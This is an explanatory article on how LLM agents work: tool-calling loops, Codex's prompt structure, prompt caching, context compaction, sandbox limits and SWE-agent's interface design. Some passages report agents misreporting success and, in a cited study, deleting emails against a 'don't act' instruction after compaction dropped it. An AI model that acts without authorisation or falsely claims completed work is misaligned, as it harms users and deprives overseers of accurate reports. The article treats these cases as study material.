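# Agentic loops: how a language model with tools and context becomes an agent, and how its behaviour is recorded and tested

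## What turns a language model into an agent

People who build software with language models now commonly use "AI agent" to mean a large language model (LLM) that calls tools in a loop until it reaches a goal or a limit. The model generates text. Ordinary software reads that text, carries out any actions requested in it, such as running a command or querying a database, and passes the results back so the model can continue. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, as do some customer-service systems. An agent can change files, accounts and databases, so the people who rely on it need to know what it did as well as what it wrote.

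### From text to tool calls

A language model takes text as input and generates a continuation. It works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and suppliers charge by the token. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the model is stateless, meaning it retains nothing from one call to the next. To continue a conversation, a chat program stores the earlier messages and resends them all with each new one. The context is all the text the model receives in one call, including instructions, tool definitions, history and any retrieved documents. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can use.

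A language model without tools cannot look up today's weather and can only generate a plausible sentence about it. In Willison's example, a developer adds a tool definition to the instructions, telling the model to get the weather by ending its reply with a request that names the function `get_weather` and a city. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model generates that request. A program finds the request, runs the function and gets back "61°, Partly cloudy". The program then adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again, which can now base its answer on a real reading.

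A tool call is a structured request that the model makes and ordinary software executes. That software, called the harness, also assembles the model's context and enforces limits. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives harnesses a common way to connect to third-party tools.

Only the harness contacts the weather service. It can run the model's request, refuse it or return an error, and its reply is the only information the model receives about what happened.

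### The loop

One call and one result are enough for the weather. A longer task needs many calls, with each one depending on what the last returned, so the harness repeats the cycle:

```
context = instructions + tool_definitions + user_request
spent = 0
repeat up to MAX_ITERATIONS times:
    reply = call_model(context)
    spent = spent + cost(reply)
    context = context + reply
    if reply contains no tool calls: return reply
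    if spent >= BUDGET: return "stopped: budget"
    for each call in reply:
        context = context + execute(call)
return "stopped: iteration limit"
```

Each pass through the loop is an iteration, consisting of one model call and the tool calls it requests. (Anthropic's documentation calls this a "turn", but others use that word for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply.) The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, or when the agent reaches its spending limit or maximum number of iterations. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the documentation for the loop inside Claude Code, the harness receives the cost of a reply only after the reply arrives, so spending can exceed the limit by the cost of that reply plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop.

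The same documentation gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`, condensed here to three iterations. In the first, the model requests a test run and the contents of the relevant files, and the harness returns three failures and the code. In the second, the model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and another test run, and all three tests pass. In the third, the model reports that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass. This reply contains no tool call, so the loop returns it and stops.

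How a run ended is poor evidence of whether it succeeded. With a limit of two iterations, the harness would have stopped after the second test run, with the code repaired but no final message. If instead the model had skipped the second test run and generated the same final message, the loop would have ended normally whether or not the code worked.

### Twelve words of definition

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had avoided the word "agent" for a couple of years because nobody seemed to mean the same thing by it. He once collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which a model sorted into 13 groups.

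"LLM" narrows the subject to systems built on language models. "Agent" means the whole system; in *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison describes it as the software that calls the model and then calls the tools the model requests. This software "runs" the tools, since a model alone can't run anything. "Tools" are the functions the harness makes available. "In a loop" means that results go back to the model for its next step. Because the earlier steps stay in the conversation, the loop also provides short-term memory without extra machinery. For long-term memory, Willison would add more tools.

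He reads "to achieve a goal" as a stopping condition for the loop. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some systems one model sets the goal for another. This is the least precise phrase in the sentence, because no line of the pseudocode tests whether the agent has reached the goal, and the loop normally ends when the model stops requesting tools. Some developers now put a second loop around the first for this reason. *The Coming Loop*, an essay on coding agents, describes harnesses that treat the model's "done" as provisional, judge whether the task is over, and if it is not, send another message or start a fresh session. The judge is often another language model, so the decision about whether the goal was met still depends on a model.

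### Workflows and agents

A loop that includes a language model is not always an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code determines the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days. In a workflow, one model call classifies the message as a refund request. Code then looks up the order by its number, checks the date against the 30-day limit, and issues or declines the refund. A second model call writes the reply. Every refund request follows these same steps. If the customer has mistyped the order number, the lookup fails, and the system does whatever its programmer wrote for that case.

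An agent receives the same message along with the shop's policy and tools to find an order, find a customer, issue a refund or hand over to a person. A search for the mistyped number returns nothing. The model may then request a search by e-mail address, find two kettles on the account and ask which one broke. No programmer fixed this sequence in advance, so the model could also request the refund straight away without checking the date. The shop can put the date check inside the refund tool, so that the code rejects a late refund whatever the model generates.

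Anthropic recommends the simplest system that does the job, which may be a single model call. Workflows suit well-defined tasks where predictability matters, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound. The two categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. In one of the article's workflow patterns, a model criticises another's draft in a loop. In another, a central model does much of the planning by breaking the task into subtasks that nobody defined in advance. Most systems probably mix workflows and agents, as the shop does once its refund tool checks dates, so it makes sense to ask whether code or the model chose each step.

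### ReAct, 2022

A well-known ancestor of the loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a language model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. An ordinary agent picks an action from a set $A$ based on its context, the sequence of past observations and actions. *ReAct* made a small formal change by enlarging the set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$ is a thought. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so affects what the model generates next.

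The main experiments in ReAct used PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, without retraining it. The prompt contained a handful of worked examples, and the model continued in the same format. For factual questions, it could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer.

ReAct's results were more mixed than its reputation suggests. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% exactly right, compared with 25.7% for the same loop without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning alone with no access to Wikipedia. On Fever, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for the loop without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning alone. The gains were larger where the model had to act. ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement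 learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

Yao and colleagues also labelled a sample of HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools and for none of ReAct's. ReAct's characteristic fault was repeating the same thoughts and actions. The researchers capped runs at seven steps for HotpotQA and five for Fever because they had found that more steps did not help. When a run hit the cap, they used a majority vote among answers reasoned without tools, which raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%.

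Researchers dispute why ReAct prompting worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. If this explanation is correct, it weakens the case for prompting a model to write out its thoughts. A model can still use the result of one action to choose the next, and many model suppliers have since built this into their interfaces as tool calling.

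### Other meanings of the word

Artificial intelligence researchers were working on agents long before language models existed, and they struggled to define them. In 1994 Michael Wooldridge reported Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers in the way "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI at large. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic definition from Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in which an agent is a system situated in an environment that it perceives and acts on in pursuit of goals. Willison (2025) quotes an even broader definition that counts worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents. These definitions also cover robots and game-playing programs that contain no language model, and they centre on the environment, which Willison's own definition does not mention. He also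 enjoys Solomon Hykes's description of an agent as "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop", which tries to join the two traditions.

OpenAI's definitions concern delegation. *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and the press pack for OpenAI's developer event in October 2025 used much the same wording, which Willison (2025) found too vague to be useful. It is too vague to describe a mechanism, but "on your behalf" introduces a person whose wishes the work is supposed to serve, which definitions based on tools and loops leave out. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* adds guardrails set by humans, and so a notion of permission. OpenAI's *Building agents* also excludes chatbot-like systems that only answer questions. It is hard to see how ReAct's Wikipedia reader could pass this last test,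 although it is an agent by Willison's definition.

Outside technical circles, "agent" often means a replacement for a member of staff, such as a support agent or a sales agent. Willison likes this sense least, but it includes something the other senses lack, a continuing role with somebody answerable for how it goes. In 2025 he called such agents science fiction, arguing that a program, unlike a person, cannot take responsibility for its actions. Better models do not resolve this objection, because it concerns accountability more than skill. A company can partly resolve it by taking on the responsibility itself. For example, Anthropic mentions support firms that charge only for the cases their agents resolve.

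The minimal definition is the most useful for analysing a run, because each of its terms corresponds to something in the software. It does not specify whose goal the agent pursued or who is responsible for the result.

### What the harness has to supply

de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines the surrounding software and not the agent, and gives four conditions that a harness must meet while the task is running: a loop, tools, management of the context, and control that does not rely on the model's obedience.

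Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, or follows fixed steps regardless of the results. The model also needs tools, because otherwise it can only work with what is already in its context. De Macedo requires that these tools let the model change its environment, by editing files or running commands, so a system that only searches and reads does not qualify as an agent, however many iterations it runs.

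Without context management, test output, file contents and abandoned attempts fill the context window, and models do worse as the useful text becomes a smaller share of it. To count as context management, a harness must choose what to keep based on the content of the task, so cutting the oldest text when space runs short doesn't qualify. The pseudocode above doesn't qualify either, because it only appends. Working harnesses add compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter substitute.

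Without control, an agent can falsely report success and nothing will catch it. A mechanism counts as control only if it works whether or not the model follows instructions. Examples are a cap on tool calls and code that re-runs the tests and accepts the work only if they pass. An instruction in the prompt does not count because the model may not follow it, and a log entry does not count because it does not change the course of the run.

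The last two conditions, context management and control, seem to describe a dependable agent rather than define what an agent is. De Macedo argues that any viable loop needs context management, even for short tasks, but the three-iteration repair of `auth.ts` would finish comfortably without it. He compares the agent harness with five related kinds of software, including kits for building agents, fixed pipelines and programs that run benchmarks, and all five already fail the first condition. So do his two further test cases, code autocompletion and a pipeline that retrieves, generates and formats. He names no system that has the loop and the tools but fails to qualify only because it lacks context management or control. In his table of failures, a system without a loop is "not an agent", while the entries for missing context management ("brittle on long tasks") and missing control ("demo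 without guarantee") are criticisms of quality.

A loop and tools are enough to make an agent, judging by how people who build small agents use the word. Ball (2025), in *How to Build an Agent*, writes a working code-editing agent in under 400 lines. *Build an autonomous agent using this simple recipe*, a letter on the education site deeplearning.ai, describes how to build a "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable agent" with a few lines of code. An agent can therefore be autonomous without being reliable. Guo and colleagues accept that a single prompt around one model can function as a lightweight agent, and they link reliability on long tasks to the software around the model. Context management and control affect whether an agent should be trusted with something like a production database.

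### What did it do, and was it what was wanted?

An agent can do the wrong thing or misreport what it did, so checking its behaviour requires records. The basic record is the transcript, which contains all the messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results from one run. Observability is the ability to work out from such records what a running system did and why. Operators of large systems often break the record into timed, nested operations called spans so that they can search thousands of runs at once.

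Judging whether the agent did what was wanted requires a standard from outside the run. An eval is a test that provides one. It gives an agent a task, and code, a model or a person grades what the agent does. A careful eval checks the outcome, meaning the state of the environment when the attempt ends, and not just the agent's account of it.

In the broken kettle case, the transcript would show that the model requested a refund, for how much and at what point. It would not show whether the shop owed the money, so someone would have to compare the request with the 30-day policy. An eval that checks only the shop's accounts would confirm that the right customer received the right amount, but it would also pass an agent that never checked the date and reached the correct result by chance.

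## Codex: one coding agent's loop, step by step

OpenAI's Codex comes as a command-line program, a cloud service and a VS Code extension, all running on the same harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through that harness. Bolin works at OpenAI, but the harness's source code is public, so anyone can check his description against it. Much of the description probably applies to other coding agents too. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark of professional tasks, describe Codex, Claude Code and a third harness, OpenClaw, as having the same main parts: a loop, a prompt builder, a tool system, subordinate agents and a component for compaction.

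### The first prompt

The user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". (A README is the file that introduces a software project.) Codex surrounds this sentence with a good deal of other text and sends it all to the Responses API, the interface through which programs call OpenAI's models. The request has three main fields, `instructions`, `tools` and `input`, which OpenAI's server arranges into a prompt, Bolin's word for the whole context of one model call. In January 2026 the order was:

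1. A system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls.
2. The tool definitions.
3. Instructions for the particular model, which come with Codex unless the user points to another file.
4. A developer message about permissions. It covers the sandbox (the limits on what commands can touch), when to ask the user before running a shell command, and which folders Codex can write to.
5. An optional developer message from the user's configuration file.
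6. An optional user message with standing instructions, which Codex collects from several places, generally putting the more specific ones later.
7. A user message about the environment. In Bolin's example it contains a working directory, `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, and a shell, `zsh`.
8. The request to add a diagram.

"Developer" and "user" are roles. The four roles, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant, which is for the model's own earlier messages. A role indicates how much weight the model should give to a piece of text. If item 6 contradicted item 4, the model should follow item 4. But a role is only a label in the prompt, and the model can still get the priorities wrong. Roles are also an unreliable guide to who wrote something. Codex writes item 7 and sends it under the user role, so a reader of the transcript can't assume that the user typed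 everything marked "user".

Each tool definition has a name, a description and a list of parameters. Bolin shows four tools: a shell tool that runs commands, a tool for updating the task plan, a web search tool provided by the API, and a weather tool from an MCP server that the user has set up. The shell tool accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit, but only the command is required. The weather tool is called `get-forecast` and takes a latitude and longitude, but its description reads "Get weather alerts for a US state". This is presumably a mistake in the example. It doesn't affect a task involving a README, but it would matter if somebody asked about the weather, because the model uses text like this to choose tools.

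### One tool call and a second prompt

The server streams the model's reply to Codex as a series of events. In Bolin's example, the first reply contains two items. One is the model's reasoning, sent as a readable summary headed "Adding an architecture diagram for README.md" and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The other is a call to the shell tool, with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and an identifier, `call_id`.

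Codex runs the command and puts the output in a third item with the same identifier, to link it to the request. It then builds the second prompt from the original eight items, unchanged and in the same order, followed by the reasoning, the tool call and the output. The model now has the text of the README and can request an edit.

Bolin leaves the edit out. The only tool call he shows reads the file, and next comes the final message, "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The items he shows contain no evidence for that statement. A full transcript should include a later tool call that changed the file, and anyone checking the work would look for that call or open the README.

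The final message ends the turn and returns control to the user. In the example, the user replies, "That's not bad, but the diagram is missing the bike shed." Codex appends its own final message and this reply to everything already in `input`, and a second turn begins.

### Sending everything again

Each prompt in the sequence therefore begins with an exact copy of the one before. The model is stateless, so some repetition is unavoidable, but the harness doesn't have to resend the conversation itself. If a program passes the parameter `previous_response_id`, the server supplies the earlier conversation from storage. Codex did not use this parameter in January. Bolin says this is because self-contained requests are simpler for whoever runs the API, and because some customers have opted into Zero Data Retention, which conflicts with storing their conversations. The encrypted reasoning also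 works without stored conversations, because the customer's machine holds the encrypted block and OpenAI keeps only the key.

The repetition adds up quickly. Suppose a run starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and every iteration adds 1,000 tokens of model output and tool results. The first call has 10,000 input tokens, the second has 11,000 and the fiftieth has 59,000. For a starting length $S$, growth $g$ and $n$ calls, the total input is

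$$nS + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which for 50 iterations comes to 500,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,725,000 tokens. Only $S + g(n-1)$ = 59,000 of them are new. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so a run of 100 iterations needs 5,950,000 input tokens, almost three and a half times as many for twice the work.

The amount of data Codex sent over the network grew in the same way. Bolin considered this the smaller problem, because running the model generally used far more resources than sending text. Resending the conversation soon became a bigger problem as models got faster. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that OpenAI's earlier flagship models generated about 65 tokens a second, and that the company wanted a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, to generate more than 1,000. At that speed, users had to wait for the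 API to reprocess the whole conversation on every request.

OpenAI's remedy, which InfoQ dates to February 2026, was a connection that stays open between calls. Codex now sends most of its traffic this way. Codex passes `previous_response_id` and only the new items, and the server keeps the earlier state in memory while the connection lasts. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* documentation states that the mode is compatible with Zero Data Retention, which removes the objection Bolin described in January. Yu and Nathan report that agent loops became 40% faster from end to end, while the documentation gives "up to roughly 40%" for runs with 20 or more tool calls.

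In the invented run, the network would now carry about 59,000 tokens of text. The model's input would still total 1,725,000 tokens, because every call depends on the whole prompt.

### How prompt caching exploits the repetition

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which let it use that token's meaning when it processes later ones. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a guide for developers, uses the phrase "she sat by the river bank", in which "river" shows which kind of bank is meant. If the next request is "she sat by the river bank on a cloudy day", the keys and values for the first six words are the same. Prompt caching saves them, so the model only has to compute keys and values for the new words. The cache does not hold replies, so the model still generates a new one each time.

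The keys and values for a token depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one word invalidates those saved for everything after it, even if the later text is identical. This is why a cache match has to start at the first token and why Codex adds new material only at the end.

Bolin says that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear instead of quadratic. That is right for the number of tokens the model has to process from scratch, which falls from 1,725,000 to 59,000 if every prefix is in the cache. It is not quite right for the bill. According to OpenAI's current guide to prompt caching, models from GPT-5.6 onwards charge 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write a token to the cache and, on most of them, 0.1 times to read it back. In units of one ordinary input token, the run costs

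$$59{,}000 \times 1.25 + 1{,}666{,}000 \times 0.1 = 240{,}350$$

or 14% of the uncached price. About 70% of that is for rereading old tokens, and this part still grows with the square of the number of calls. At 100 iterations the bill is 720,350 units, three times as much.

These figures assume that saved prefixes are always available. By default, OpenAI guarantees cached pricing for 30 minutes after the last use, so a user who waits longer than that between turns may pay to write the whole prompt to the cache again. The saved numbers are also stored on individual machines, and heavy traffic can send a request to a machine that doesn't have them. The invented run reads 97% of its input from the cache. OpenAI's guide reports over 90% for a real multi-turn agent, which it doesn't name.

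In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC measured the savings independently of the model suppliers. They had agents answer research questions by searching the web. Each agent had 10,000 tokens of instructions, and the researchers ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method. With the best method for each model, caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%. The time before the first token of a reply fell by 6% to 31%.

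Lumer and colleagues recommend caching only the fixed instructions, because caching the full conversation saved about the same amount of money and made one model, GPT-4o, 8.8% slower to start replying. That advice would work poorly for a long coding run, because their instructions were large compared with the rest of the conversation. In the invented run, the history soon becomes longer than the first 10,000 tokens, and caching only those tokens would save 25% of the input cost, compared with 86% for caching everything.

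### What breaks the cache

A change does more damage the earlier it falls in the prompt. Bolin lists changes to the tools, model, sandbox settings, approval mode and working directory, and OpenAI's guides list several more.

| Change during a conversation | First affected part of the prompt | Way to keep the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, removing, redefining or reordering tools | Tool definitions, near the start | Keep the list fixed and restrict which tools the model may call, or add new definitions at the end |
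| Switching model | Model-specific instructions | None |
| Changing sandbox or approval settings | Permissions message | Append a new permissions message |
| Changing working directory | Environment message | Append a new environment message |
| Changing the model's reasoning effort | Hidden system instructions | Append a configuration update, on models that support it |
| Putting the current time in the instructions | Wherever the time appears | Move it to the end, or out of the prompt |
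| Compacting the history | First item that compaction replaces | Keep the opening instructions unchanged |

Changes to the tool list cause the most trouble because tools come so early in the prompt. Codex had a bug of this kind when it first supported MCP tools. Park's *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic (#2611)* traces it to a HashMap, a data structure that does not guarantee the order in which its contents are read back. The same tools could appear in a different order from one turn to the next. The prompt then differed from its second item onwards, so almost none of the earlier work could be reused. Park's fix sorts the tools by name before Codex sends them.

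A bug like this is easy to overlook because the agent can go on editing files and passing tests as before, and the only symptoms are higher bills and slower replies. The caching fault in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 was different, as it also contributed to a loss of quality. At current prices, if the order changed before every call in the invented run, Codex would write all 1,725,000 tokens to the cache and never read any back. The input would cost 2,156,250 units, nine times the figure with a working cache and a quarter more than with no cache at all.

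Sorting the tools doesn't prevent a cache miss when the list changes. An MCP server can notify Codex in the middle of a conversation that its tools have changed. If Codex updates the definitions immediately, the cache misses and the model has to process the conversation again. If Codex ignores the notification, the model is left with an out-of-date list. The API now lets developers declare extra tools partway through a conversation, or let the model search for them. Either way, the new definitions go at the end of the context, so the earlier part can stay cached.

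Codex handles changes to its own settings in a similar way. If the user changes the sandbox settings halfway through, Codex leaves item 4 as it is and appends a second developer message in the same format. If the working directory changes, it appends a second environment message. The prompt then contains two incompatible descriptions of what the agent may do, and the model has to treat the later one as current. But anyone reading the transcript afterwards can see which permissions the model had been given at each point, a history that editing item 4 would have overwritten.

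OpenAI has also changed its caching rules since January. Older models saved prefixes at regular intervals through the text. From GPT-5.6, the automatic save points fall at the ends of certain messages and tool results. *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports as a bug that prompts with a long shared opening and a different last message no longer matched. OpenAI's guide treats this as intended and advises developers to mark the end of the shared part themselves. The new scheme suits Codex because Codex adds whole new items, and the previous prompt will usually have ended at a save point. A harness that lengthened its last message instead would not match the prefix saved there.

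With GPT-6.2, the server also moved the contents of the `instructions` field from third place to the end of the prompt, after `input`. Text there never comes from the cache, so OpenAI charges full price for it on every call. The guide recommends putting lasting instructions in a developer message at the start of `input`. Bolin's eight-item list is therefore accurate for the models of January 2026 but not for the newest ones.

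### Compaction and what it loses

Caching reduces the computation needed to process a long prompt but doesn't shorten it. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and the prompt will eventually approach the context window's limit. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing `input` with a shorter list of items.

In an early version, the user had to type `/compact` to compact the conversation. Codex then sent the model the existing conversation with instructions to summarise it, and used the resulting message as the new starting point. OpenAI later added a compaction endpoint to the Responses API, which Codex calls automatically once the conversation passes a set number of tokens. The endpoint returns a list that includes an encrypted item, which Bolin describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. More recently, OpenAI has let the server compact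 the conversation during an ordinary request, without a separate call.

Compaction breaks the cache, but it can still lower the total cost of a long run. Suppose the invented run continues for another 50 iterations. Without compaction, the additional input costs 480,000 units at the prices above. If compaction first reduces the prompt to 15,000 tokens, none of which match the cache, the cost is about 278,000 units. This includes the input for making the summary but not the cost of generating it.

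The larger risk is losing information. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that what compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps, even if the harness stores the full history. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that a model has to decide mid-task what to keep, and may misjudge what the agent will need later.

Some losses during compaction result from how the software works. According to OpenAI's compaction guide, automatic compaction on the server preserves tools that a developer declared partway through the conversation. If the developer triggers compaction explicitly or uses the separate endpoint, those tools disappear unless the next request supplies them again. Codex sends its main instructions and tool list in fields separate from `input`, so replacing `input` doesn't remove them. Anything the user typed is in `input`, so it survives only if the compacted list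 includes it or the harness adds it back.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how compaction affects instructions of this sort. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to review an e-mail inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. The researchers then compacted the conversation and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted e-mails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the user's instruction.

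Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions only to 13, so the missing instruction can't be the whole explanation. In the session Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional mail and spam, which gives an agent a reason to delete things even when the prohibition has been repeated.

In their wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. These tests mainly used smaller models and long conversations partly assembled from unrelated pieces, which probably makes one passing instruction harder to pick out. The summaries kept somewhat more of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, but no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% by extracting the constraints separately and attaching them to the summary.

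Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on long programming and research tasks. Two models with million-token context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacted often enough to judge, and compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made little difference to their scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did worse with early compaction on one of the three benchmarks, reproducing published research. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. The samples were small, with two runs for each task and setting and only three papers to reproduce.

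Compaction did more harm to rules than to scores. One benchmark asks the agent to rebuild a program from scratch, and its prompt contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

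The researchers' explanation is that an agent can recover much of what it loses from its own files. If Codex lost the contents of the README, it could run `cat README.md` again. But if the summary left out the user's initial instruction not to touch the installation section, no command would recover it. Saving the full conversation to a file and noting its location in the summary did not improve scores either, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A rule written into the harness or a project file that the agent reads should be safer than one mentioned in conversation.

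Both studies examined readable summaries, so neither establishes how much Codex's encrypted item retains. Users could read and correct the old `/compact` summary, but they can't read the encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. If Codex now broke a rule after compaction, the earlier transcript could show that the user had stated the rule, but not whether the rule was still in the model's context.

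### The limits of the sandbox

The permissions message describes a sandbox. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which makes it control in de Macedo's sense. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a user's own machine have no network access by default and can write only to the current project and temporary folders. Some paths within the project are also read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's version history. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask, for example before a command uses the network. Users can loosen these limits or switch them off.

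Bolin states that the sandbox described in the permissions message applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Codex does not sandbox tools from MCP servers, which must supply their own safeguards. With the default settings, a shell command that tried to upload the README would fail, but an MCP tool with access to the user's account on a code-hosting site might still publish it, because the server connects to the site from outside the sandbox.

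Codex relies partly on approval for these tools. It always asks before calling an MCP tool labelled destructive, but the tool's developer supplies that label, so Codex may not ask before calling a deletion tool whose label is missing or misleading. Approval also protects the user only if whoever answers the request understands what the call will do, and in some configurations another model answers instead of the user.

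*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter settings for OpenAI's own staff. Administrators can require employees to keep the sandbox on, and the network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also logs users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and MCP server use. When conventional security software flags a process or a changed file, the company's security team can use these logs to find the request that led to it. Codex does not export such logs by default, so an organisation that wants a central record of MCP calls has to turn on export in advance.

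## SWE-agent and its successors: how much the tools and the harness matter

Codex surrounds its model with a lot of software, and it isn't obvious how much an agent's success depends on that software. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SWE-agent* by keeping the model fixed and changing the commands it could use. They called the commands and the format of the computer's responses the agent-computer interface (ACI). They argued that models need tools designed for them, just as human programmers have editors and search panels. This is partly because a model can't skim, so every line of output takes up context, whether or not it is useful.

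They tested the idea on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks drawn from GitHub issues in 12 Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and an issue, such as a bug report, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A task counts as solved if all its tests then pass.

### Commands designed for a model

SWE-agent kept the ordinary Linux shell and added commands for three jobs:

- **Searching.** `find_file`, `search_file` and `search_dir` return a summary of at most 50 matches. If there are more, the agent gets no matches, only a suggestion to write a narrower query.
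- **Viewing.** `open` displays up to 100 lines of a file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to a line.
- **Editing.** `edit 404:407` replaces lines 404 to 407 with new text and displays the result. A syntax checker runs first. If the edit would break the code, the harness discards it and returns the error with a snippet of the file before and after.

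A plain shell can do all of this, but less conveniently. To change several lines, a model has to rewrite the whole file or write a complicated `sed` command, and neither prints what changed.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench. The same model solved 1.3% when it received some retrieved files and had to write its changes in one go. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, SWE-agent solved 18.0% and an agent with a plain shell solved 11.0%. Yang and colleagues also report an advantage of 10.7 points over the shell agent, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a worked demonstration in its prompt to a shell agent without one. The gap is 7 points when both have a demonstration and 9 when neither does.

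The researchers then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Solved on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| Full version | 18.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| `edit` without the syntax checker | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results displayed one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer displays 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer displays the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept in full, not just the last five results | 15.0% |
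| No demonstration | 16.3% |

With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller differences could be chance, though the larger ones are less likely to be. The one-at-a-time search imitated how people step through matches in an editor, and the agent did worse with it than with no search commands. The agent tended to request the next match until it had seen every one, which used up its budget or its context window.

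The syntax checker addressed failed edits, which occurred at least once in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

Even so, the interface could fix only some of the failures, because better commands help a model carry out an edit but don't ensure that the edit is right. When the researchers had another model classify the unsolved tasks, about half involved a solution that was wrong or too narrow, while runs of failed edits accounted for 23.4%.

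### What makes a tool easy to use

A model learns about a tool from its definition and its results, so both need to be clear. Anthropic recommends descriptive parameter names, examples and a statement of what input the tool requires. The weather tool in Bolin's Codex example is unclear because its name and description don't match. When an agent has many tools, Anthropic also advises namespacing, or grouping related tools under a common label. For example, two tools called `search` are easier to tell apart if they are renamed `orders_search` and `customers_search`.

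The format of a request can cause errors even when the model has chosen the right action. Anthropic advises against formats that require counting or escaping. A standard patch file, for example, states how many lines each block contains before the lines themselves, so the model has to give the length of code it hasn't written yet. Code inside JSON, a common data format, needs a backslash before every double quotation mark and `\n` in place of every line break. SWE-agent's `edit` command avoids both problems because the model copies line numbers from the viewer and writes the replacement code as ordinary text.

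Tool output should show the model what happened without filling its context. When a command produces no output, SWE-agent returns a message saying that it ran successfully, because the model might otherwise mistake the lack of output for failure. Its limits on search results and file views matter more in longer runs, where output accumulates.

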